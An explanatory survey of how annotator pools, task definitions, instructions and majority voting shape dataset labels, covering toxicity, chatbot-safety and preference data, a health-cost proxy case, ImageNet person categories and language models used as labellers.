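Some developers post tasks on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pay workers a small amount per task. Others hire contractors through a vendor or use their own specialists. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead used unpaid volunteers from LabintheWild, a website whose visitors take part in experiments to learn something about themselves.

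Each recruitment method attracts different people. Santy and colleagues note that most Mechanical Turk workers live in the United States or India, and surveys have found that most crowdworkers are between 18 and 34. Developers' requirements narrow the pool further. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) asked a vendor for English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35. The vendor chose the highest scorers among candidates who got at least 75% on a 50-question test on toxicity.

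A test like this screens out careless people, but it can also screen out people whose idea of toxicity differs from the test writers', so Goyal and colleagues left out ambiguous examples about the groups they wanted to study. Their pool of annotators was still much younger than the American public and included nobody from the other countries where people might use a toxicity classifier. Whether this matters depends on how much age, nationality and other characteristics affect the labels.

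### Error, taste and group differences

Suppose two annotators disagree about whether a comment is toxic. One of them may have misread it. They may simply have different tastes, for example if one of them minds swearing more. Or they may belong to groups that tend to judge such comments differently because of their experiences. A simple model separates these possibilities:

rating = item + group + annotator + noise

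The item term is how toxic people find the comment on average. The group term is how much the annotator's group differs from that average, and the annotator term is how much the annotator differs from their group. Noise is how much the rating changes when the same person rates the same comment again.

If n people rate a comment, and their individual tastes and noise have variances σ²(annotator) and σ²(noise), the random part of their average rating has the variance

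(σ²(annotator) + σ²(noise)) / n

Recruiting more people therefore reduces the effects of both taste and noise, while asking the same people again reduces only noise. The item term, which is what the developer wants to measure, remains, and so does the group term. As n grows, the average approaches the item term plus the groups' effects, weighted by each group's share of the pool. A developer can change the groups' contribution only by changing their shares or reweighting the answers.

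Suppose group A gives a comment an average of 3.0 on a five-point scale and group B gives it 3.6. If half of a product's users belong to each group, the users' average is 3.3. An annotator pool that is 90% A will give about 3.06, which is 0.24 too low. If individual ratings vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1, the typical random error is 0.45 with five annotators and 0.10 with a hundred. Most projects use only three to five annotators per item, so chance usually affects a single label more than the pool's composition does. But random errors largely cancel out across the thousands of comments a model learns from, while the error from the pool's composition remains if it is in the same direction each time.

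*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which individual annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. If the labels are yes or no and people depart from their usual answer at random, that rate implies that they do so in about 15% of answers. Even someone who knew an annotator's views perfectly could then predict only about 85% of that person's labels.

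Developers who try to remove error may also remove sincere disagreement. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, then excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the ratings, also lists unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators as a warning sign that led to a manual check. The exclusions removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. The excluded men may well have been careless, but a check that counts disagreement against raters can also exclude people who hold a minority view. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish careless raters from those who sincerely disagree.

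### Evidence that the annotators matter

Labels are most strongly associated with annotators' attitudes. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans through Mechanical Turk to rate the same 15 posts: five prejudiced against Black people, five in African American Language (AAL) and five containing swearing. The annotators also answered questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows the correlation between each annotator characteristic and how offensive annotators found the anti-Black posts. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of variation between annotators that the characteristic accounts for on its own.

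| Annotator characteristic | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | about 0.16 | 2% |
| Being Black rather than white | about 0.10 | 1% |

Sap and colleagues reported the last two as differences in standard deviations (0.32 and 0.30), which are converted to correlations here. The shares can't be added up, because people who hold one of these attitudes often hold others. They would also be smaller for single labels, since averaging each person's ratings over five posts removes some of the noise. Even so, annotators' beliefs about race mattered far more than their own race. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators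 rated them 3.59.

Sap and colleagues had also expected white annotators to find the AAL posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and more conservative annotators rated AAL posts as more offensive and more racist. A developer who recruited more Black annotators without considering annotators' attitudes might therefore change the labels on AAL posts less than expected. This evidence is limited because the first study had only five AAL posts and about 80 Black annotators.

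Goyal and colleagues compared a pool of African American annotators, a pool of LGBTQ annotators, and a control pool of annotators who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which the researchers had picked because they mentioned one of the two groups. The pools gave similar ratings overall. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The control pool's odds did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds of calling a comment a threat were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

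Although these overall differences were small, the average toxicity rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. The disagreements went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the totals. The simple model would need another term for each combination of group and item to describe them.

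But much of that 12% could be chance, because averages of five ratings are noisy. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two sets of five people from the same pool would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. A second control pool would have shown how much of the disagreement was chance. Comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity group more often (71%) than comments without them (about 50%). That suggests real differences between the groups of raters, although comments about identity may also be harder for everyone to judge.

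DICES has far more ratings per item, so gaps on single conversations are easier to see. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white annotators. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical. Across 1,340 conversations, they found no clear effect of race or gender alone. Combinations of the two mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than white annotators to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction.

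Expertise made a larger difference than most of these characteristics. Google's safety specialists disagreed with the majority of DICES annotators on 34% of the 350 conversations. The specialist chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The specialists also write the company's rating guidelines, so their training may explain more of the disagreement than their backgrounds do.

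### Whose judgements do existing datasets match?

Santy and colleagues asked whose judgements existing labels resemble. They had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabel 300 items from each of two datasets, Social Chemistry (on whether actions are socially acceptable) and Dynahate (on hate speech). They correlated each demographic group's average answers with the original labels. For Dynahate, the correlation was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else. For Social Chemistry, it was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.45 for those from Latin America.

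Some of these gaps are probably due to sample size. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 of the Social Chemistry answers, or about 28 per item, while Latin Americans supplied 281, or about one per item. One person's answer is a much noisier measure of a group's view than an average of 28, and noise lowers a correlation. Small groups did not always score low, however. People from what the researchers call Confucian countries supplied only 528 answers but had a correlation of 0.75.

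Santy and colleagues also conclude that datasets tend to match the people who originally labelled them. Their results support this for language and country, but not for every characteristic. Social Chemistry's original annotators were mostly women and mostly in their thirties, but its labels matched men (0.73) about as well as women (0.74), and people in their twenties (0.74) better than people in their thirties (0.66).

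### Weak and null results

Biester and colleagues (2022), however, found no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four language tasks, according to *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023). The tasks included judging how similar two words are and whether one sentence follows from another. There is less reason to expect men and women to disagree about these than about insults relating to gender.

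Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model predict how each person labels toxicity. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same sizes.

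The real groups produced no significant improvement over the basic model or the random groups. For women's labels, for example, the accuracy score (F1, on a scale from 0 to 100) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. An important limitation, which Orlikowski and colleagues discuss, is that the basic model already had about 17 labels from each person, and these may provide whatever information the person's group would have added.

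*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski and others, 2025) makes that explanation less likely. Training language models on people's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their individual ratings. Training on each person's own earlier ratings helped by a relatively large margin. The four attributes leave out a lot, including the political and racial attitudes that mattered most in Sap and colleagues' study.

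The pattern is similar in the DICES ratings, where Homan and colleagues' model accounted for about 59% of the variation using only the annotator and conversation for each rating. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to about 60%. Most of the variation that demographics could explain was already included in the differences between individual annotators.

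Recruiting people for their experience may not change labels either. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had direct experience of the topic, for example as migrants. The participants with this experience found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the others did, but did not rate them as more harmful.

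A conversation beforehand did change the ratings. A language model asked some of the annotators about their experiences, and their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for people who went straight to labelling. They also agreed with each other less. They may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm, although that would more likely have increased agreement. Munir and colleagues had picked posts on which people's backgrounds were likely to matter, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary comments.

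### Why group averages can differ when individuals are unpredictable

These findings are compatible, because a difference between group averages is a poor guide to any one person's ratings. In Sap and colleagues' study, the gap between Black and white annotators on the anti-Black posts was 0.30 standard deviations. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Researchers can detect that difference reliably with hundreds of annotators, but someone who used it to guess an individual's rating would do barely better than chance. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

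Even in the lynching conversation, where the gap between Black and white annotators was unusually large, an annotator's label remains quite uncertain when you know their race, though knowing it helps. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black annotator and "not unsafe" for every white one would be right for 32 of the 48 people (67%), compared with 25 (52%) for guessing "unsafe" for everyone.

The effect of demographics also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) used demographics to predict ratings in five datasets. The table shows agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance) and the demographic characteristic with the largest estimated effect on ratings (its coefficient).

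| Dataset | Annotators | Agreement | Largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 123 | 0.24 | 0.56 (race) |
| Offensiveness | 262 | 0.29 | 1.35 (age) |
| Politeness | 506 | 0.44 | 1.43 (race) |
| Toxicity | 17,172 | 0.27 | 2.06 (age) |
| Doctor–patient communication | 589 | 0.29 | 2.53 (age) |

DICES has the lowest agreement and the smallest coefficient, so differences between the recorded groups don't explain most of the disagreement about safety. Politeness has the highest agreement but a much larger coefficient. The coefficients are only roughly comparable because they depend on each dataset's rating scale, and DICES has only three possible answers. They also don't measure the share of variation that the groups explain, and a large coefficient may describe a small group.

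Orlikowski and colleagues drew their sample from the toxicity dataset. Age has a large coefficient in that dataset, but adding age groups did not help them predict individuals' labels. Xu, Derricks and colleagues had more success with a different model, which sends each rating through components chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. On the toxicity data, it predicted ratings better than all the alternatives for every demographic group. Only 40% of the annotators in that test had appeared in training, and group membership may be more useful when a model has little other information about a person. But the model also differed from the alternatives in its design, so demographics may not explain its advantage.

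### Preference data

Chatbot developers also depend on annotators for preference data. They train a reward model on people's choices between answers to predict which answer those people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The group of annotators can be very small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. With so few people, individual tastes may not average out, and one prolific contractor can make thousands of the comparisons.

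Two public datasets draw on much wider pools of annotators. For PRISM, released in 2024, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and collected their ratings of answers in about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The researchers found that a varied pool isn't enough if the answers are too similar, as language models' answers to the same prompt often are. People can't express a preference for a kind of answer they aren't shown, so the researchers prompted models to produce deliberately different ones.

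*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that Mire and colleagues (2025) found reward models to be about 4% less accurate on average on texts in African American Language (AAL), and that the models often preferred White Mainstream English. The annotators may be partly responsible, but developers build reward models from language models trained on filtered text that contains very little AAL. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train the same reward model on preferences from different pools of annotators.

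### Does a more diverse pool change the trained model?

Goyal and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with toxicity classifiers, training the same type of model on each pool's labels. The table shows the probability that each classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, on three sets of test comments.

| Test | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
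|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The choice of pool changed the classifiers, but no classifier was best on every test. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did best on the first two tests and worst on the third. An ordinary crowd labelled the third test, so the low score there may partly mean that the LGBTQ pool disagreed with that crowd. Chance differences in training may also explain some of the gaps.

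The effects on identity words varied by pool and by word. The control pool's classifier had trouble separating harmless comments containing "gay", "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim" from toxic comments without those words. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did better with all four, though only slightly for "gay". The African American pool's classifier did better for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". One comment supporting gay marriage scored 0.52 for toxicity with the control pool's classifier and 0.12 with the LGBTQ pool's. A harm filter that removed everything above 0.5 would keep this comment only if it used the LGBTQ pool's classifier.

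These results support matching annotators to content more than they support diversity in general. Goyal and colleagues recommend checking comments that mention an identity group with annotators from that group. A pool that mirrors the population would often fail to do this. African Americans make up about 13% of the US population, so with five annotators chosen at random, about half of all comments would have no African American annotator. When a developer includes more groups, how it combines their answers determines each group's influence on the final label.

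## How do task definitions, instructions and majority votes shape labels?

Before hiring annotators, a developer decides what the labels should record, which answers to allow and how to word the question. These decisions can skew a dataset even if every annotator is careful and every record is accurate.

### Health costs as a proxy for medical need

The American health programmes mentioned earlier, which use cost as a proxy for need, give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Many health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored in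 the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because less was spent on their care, $1,801 a year less than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, childcare, mistrust of doctors and discrimination.

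To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available at the time of prediction. A more realistic estimate comes from three models the researchers trained in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

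| Label used in training | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group. The model trained on chronic conditions found more illness but less spending. Cost was therefore a reasonable label for a programme meant partly to save money, but a poor one for finding the sickest patients. The number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for need. Patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the count probably still understates the needs of people with poor access to care.

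The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the skew. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the label worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

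*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the same case and found that when developers have only the proxy, leaving out some predictors can make a model both more accurate about need and more equitable. This is because a predictor can improve estimates of cost while making estimates of illness worse, for example if it reflects how easily someone can see a specialist. Where several labels are available, a developer may not need much data to compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method for finding the least biased of these three labels worked with a sample of only 1,024 patients.

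### ImageNet's categories for people

A labelling task also needs a list of possible answers. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. Researchers used search engines to find candidate pictures for each category. Workers on Mechanical Turk then clicked on the pictures that showed it, and they could reject a picture but not the category.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them (56%) as unsafe to use as labels for photographs. Some were slurs, but others were ordinary words, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", that could cause offence if applied to the wrong person. The students were told to flag anything potentially unsafe, so the 56% includes categories that are not insults.

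Crowdworkers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 averaged at least 4, the threshold Yang and colleagues chose after looking at the results. "Vegetarian", "epidemiologist" and "great-niece" were among those that averaged less than 4.

Workers had nevertheless confirmed pictures for these categories. Yang and colleagues suggest that people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows something, and that search engines return the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian", for example, brings up people in traditional costume. A worker who accepts such a picture may be right about the person in it, but a model trained on the collection could learn to associate Bahamians with traditional costume.

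An accuracy test would not necessarily reveal this. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and it recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, 89% of the time. The pictures were easy to recognise because many showed ancient objects instead of people. Like the hospital software, the classifier accurately predicted a label that had little to do with its intended meaning.

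The workers' ratings had a similar flaw, because they measured what people could imagine, which is only a proxy for what a picture can show. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although a photograph can show only that someone is female, not that she is someone's daughter. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few workers knew the word "cotter".

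### Instructions, examples and layout

What annotators are told about a text can also change how they label it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found a correlation between African American Language (AAL) and toxicity labels in several widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in AAL or its author identified as African American. In an experiment, annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in AAL were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

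*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes this as evidence that part of the problem lies in the annotation rather than the tweets. This is fair, since information about a tweet changed its label while the words stayed the same. But the experiment can't show which label was right. Some annotators may have understood the tweet better, while others may have worried about seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's dialect or race can also feed their prejudices. Developers who use such a notice should therefore check the new labels with speakers of the dialect.

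Examples in the instructions strongly influence the text that annotators write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 English datasets, mostly of questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same wording pattern, and so did about 60% of the items that workers then wrote. In one dataset, 36% of the sample questions in the instructions asked for a name, in forms such as "What is the full name", as did 57% of the training questions.

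This overlap does not prove that workers copied the examples, because a pattern may suit the task. Most people would ask about duration with "how long", for instance. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. The share of "how long" questions was 68% with examples and 38% without, and the share of questions asking for a name was 32% with examples and 8% without. Only ten people took part, but the differences are large and suggest that the examples made both patterns more common.

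Models trained only on questions that followed the pattern did worse on other questions. A smaller model averaged 55.9 on questions that followed the pattern and 42.2 on the others, while a larger one averaged 54.5 and 50.0. An ordinary test would hide much of this weakness, because the workers who wrote the test questions had read the same examples. Showing workers more examples isn't enough if the examples resemble each other. The datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a varied and growing collection.

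The research covered wording, not social groups, but workers could copy patterns in either from the sample questions. If every sample question about a doctor used "he", workers would probably write more questions about male doctors, and the developer might then blame the workers' stereotypes for the imbalance.

The layout of the task also affects the labels. Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets were hateful or offensive, then trained models on the labels from each version. Both the labels and the models' predictions differed between versions. Xu and Jurgens list other influences in their survey, including fatigue, the order of items and the answer scale. People disagree more on a detailed scale than on a yes-or-no question, so two datasets can differ in agreement even if the annotators hold the same views.

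### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of labelling task. In a prescriptive task, annotators apply a rule, such as "mark a comment as abusive if it insults a named person". In a descriptive task, they give their own view by answering a question such as "does this comment offend you?"

Disagreement between annotators means different things in different labeling tasks. If two people disagree about whether a comment insults a named person, one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the developer can retrain the annotators or rewrite the rule. If they disagree about whether the comment offends them, both may be right, and correcting either would damage the data.

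Prescriptive labelling suits a company that has to enforce a published policy, because people who post similar comments should receive the same treatment. Descriptive labelling suits a developer who wants to know how readers will react. Some tasks mix the two, for example by asking whether "a reasonable person" would find a comment offensive. Some annotators will then give their own opinion and others will guess at the public's, so the labels measure neither well.

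Clear rules can make annotators more consistent, but they don't make a dataset neutral. If a rule counts every use of a slur as abusive, annotators who apply it perfectly will label friendly uses among members of the targeted group as abuse. The person who wrote the rule introduced this skew, so recruiting more diverse annotators would not remove it.

Descriptive tasks depend on honest answers. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who try to give the answers they think the client wants because they could otherwise lose pay. A developer who asks for opinions but drops annotators who often disagree with others is likely to get such answers.

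### The arithmetic of majority votes

Once several people have labelled an item, most developers reduce their answers to one. Suppose that 80% of an annotator pool would each flag a certain comment as offensive with probability 0.3. The other 20% belong to the minority group that the comment mentions, and would each flag it with probability 0.8. A randomly chosen annotator flags it with probability

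0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4

If three annotators are chosen at random, the probability that at least two of them flag the comment is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

The comment therefore gets the label "offensive" about 35% of the time. A panel of three annotators from the minority group would label it offensive 90% of the time. The table shows the results for larger panels.

| Annotators per comment | "Offensive" majority, whole pool | "Offensive" majority, minority group only |
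|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 35% | 90% |
| 5 | 32% | 94% |
| 25 | 15% | over 99% |
| 101 | 2% | over 99% |

As with average ratings, adding annotators from the same pool does not remove the skew. It makes the majority vote more likely to be "not offensive", because the probability that a random annotator flags the comment stays at 0.4, below one half. If half of the annotators came from the minority group, this probability would be 0.55, and most large panels would label the comment offensive.

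Whether "not offensive" is a mistake depends on what the label is meant to record. If it should record what most users think, and the minority group makes up 20% of users, "not offensive" is correct and a larger panel is better. If it should record whether the comment offends the people it mentions, "not offensive" is wrong, and a larger panel is more likely to make that mistake.

A developer could instead flag a comment whenever at least one of three annotators flags it. That would catch this comment 78% of the time. But if each annotator has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless comment by mistake, this rule would flag 14% of such comments, compared with 0.7% under majority voting. In a dataset where most comments are harmless, these false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases.

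### Training on disagreement

Developers can avoid this loss of information by keeping every answer. Suppose a dataset contains many comments like the one above, and a model gives each of them a probability q of being offensive. If the model learns from the individual answers, its average training error is

−(0.4 × log q + 0.6 × log(1 − q))

which is lowest when q = 0.4, however many people labelled each comment. If it learns from majority labels instead, the best q is 0.35 with three annotators and 0.02 with 101. A developer who pays for more annotators and then takes a majority vote can therefore end up with a model that knows less about the disagreement.

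A developer who has already collected the answers can easily keep them, but three answers give only a rough idea of how a whole population would split. Keeping them also preserves careless mistakes along with sincere disagreement. A probability of 0.4 is still an average that describes neither group in the example.

Other methods model the annotators. Xu and Jurgens sort these methods into three families. The oldest goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979) and assumes that each item has one true label. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, giving more weight to reliable annotators. This helps find careless workers, but it could make matters worse in the example. Annotators from the minority group would often differ from the rest, and the method could treat the disagreement as unreliability and give their answers less weight.

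The second family treats each annotator as a separate prediction task. The model processes the text in a shared component, then predicts each annotator's label with a separate component. This works badly when there are thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. Methods in the third family therefore represent each annotator by a learned list of numbers, which lets the model use what it has learned from similar annotators. One of these methods, jury learning, lets a developer choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and predicts how its members would vote.

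Models that preserve individual annotators' perspectives can be more informative than majority voting. Davani and colleagues (2022) found that they can also outperform it on subjective tasks, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. But the developer still has to decide whose predicted answers to use. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations of such models describe how performance varies between groups without stating what would be fair.

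### Reflection and stress during labelling

The methods above take annotators' answers as given, but those answers also depend on how people approach the task. In the study of ambiguous posts described earlier, Munir and colleagues tried to get annotators to recall their own experience before labelling. Annotators read about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed it with a language model for up to five turns. The model then rewrote the conversation as a short first-person account, which annotators could consult while they labelled ten posts.

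The conversation raised the average harm rating and changed the reasons people gave. In a sample of 240 explanations, 51% of those written after the conversation drew on the annotator's own position or experience, compared with 21% in the control group. The share that appealed only to the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. The effect on ratings varied by topic. For posts about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 out of 5. For posts about gender, the average barely changed but people's ratings spread further apart, which a developer who looked only at averages would have missed.

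The main drawback is that sessions take longer, with a median of 51 minutes compared with 44 for the control group. A developer could reuse the conversation for later tasks, so the extra time per label would fall as people labelled more. Munir and colleagues also warn that annotators may start to follow the language model's version of their experience, and that someone could use such a conversation to push ratings in a chosen direction. The study shows that reflection can change labels, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better.

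Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, used a form instead of a conversation. They asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of short texts, say which parts of their identity seemed relevant, highlight the words that influenced them and explain their reasoning. Some workers reconsidered their views or acknowledged how little they knew about someone else's situation. The task took 32 minutes on average and cost about £4.80 per person at £9 an hour. Some workers found it emotionally demanding. The study had no control group, so it can't estimate how much the form changed ratings.

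Annotators' working conditions might influence labels in a less deliberate way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who work under prolonged stress may come to prefer different chatbot answers. Suppose annotators normally prefer a very reassuring answer to a more measured one 50% of the time, but 60% of the time when under strain. If 70% of the comparisons come from people under strain, the recorded preference will be

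0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

More comparisons under the same conditions wouldn't bring this figure back to 0.5, and people under the same strain might shift together and still agree with each other. This is only a hypothesis so far, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but report no results. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than compare chatbot answers.

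### Tasks that need one answer

*The Consensus Trap* argues that developers should record the range of human views instead of looking for a single right answer. That is a good aim for a dataset about offensiveness, but some questions do have one right answer. If two radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, a biopsy can settle it, and a record of their different views is useful mainly for finding out why one of them was wrong. People also often contradict their own earlier answers, so more disagreement is plain error than the paper suggests.

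Other tasks have no single true answer but still need one rule. A forum has to keep or remove each comment, and its users can reasonably expect moderators to apply the same standard to everyone. A hospital with 100 places has to choose some way to rank its patients. Both would still have to make these decisions if more views were recorded.

However, the forum can store every annotator's answer and still make one decision per comment. It could adopt a rule such as "remove a comment if at least 60% of annotators from the group it mentions find it offensive". With enough annotators from that group, this rule would almost certainly remove the comment in the example, which 80% of the group would flag. If users objected that the rule was too strict, the forum could raise the threshold and reapply the rule to the same answers. If it had kept only the majority labels, it would have to pay people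 to label the comments again.

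## Does labelling by language models remove annotator bias?

The forum could also ask a language model to relabel its comments. Developers and researchers use models as annotators in three main ways. Some let a model label every item without human help. Others use pre-annotation, in which a model suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Those who want the views of a particular group sometimes use persona prompting, telling the model to answer as, for example, a 30-year-old Black woman. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's labels, but a model has its own labelling tendencies, many of them learned from text and judgements that people produced.

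### The advantages

Models cost much less per label than people and are often at least as accurate. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that models match or outperform crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT-3.5 outperformed crowdworkers but not trained annotators, and another in which ChatGPT-4 outperformed both. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

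Language models label text cheaply, so researchers can cover far more material. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million news comments for toxicity. They then used it to relabel the 980,000 replies among them with the previous comment shown. In an earlier project, people who could see the previous comment had relabelled only about 9,900 of these replies.

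A developer can also compare written labelling rules. For example, a developer unsure whether a friendly use of a slur should count as abuse could label the whole dataset twice, once with a rule that counts it and once with a rule that doesn't, and then count how many labels change in each dialect.

Models also repeat their answers more reliably than people do. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments, 2.4% of its answers changed. In the study of four language tasks mentioned earlier, individual people were inconsistent about 25% of the time, although those tasks were different.

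### Why consistent labels can still be biased

Getting the same labels from a language model each time shows only that there is little noise. In the earlier model of ratings (item + group + annotator + noise), using one language model is like using one annotator. Running it a hundred times would average out the noise but leave its own tendencies in every label.

Haiku tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged such comments too often.

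This error reversed a finding about online conversations. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. The same error could make a community look more toxic if its members often address each other directly, though Yue and Vance did not compare social groups.

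Higher overall agreement with human labels doesn't rule out this problem. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, its labels agreed with the human ones more than those from Google's Gemma 3 did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while both the human labels and Gemma's showed it falling.

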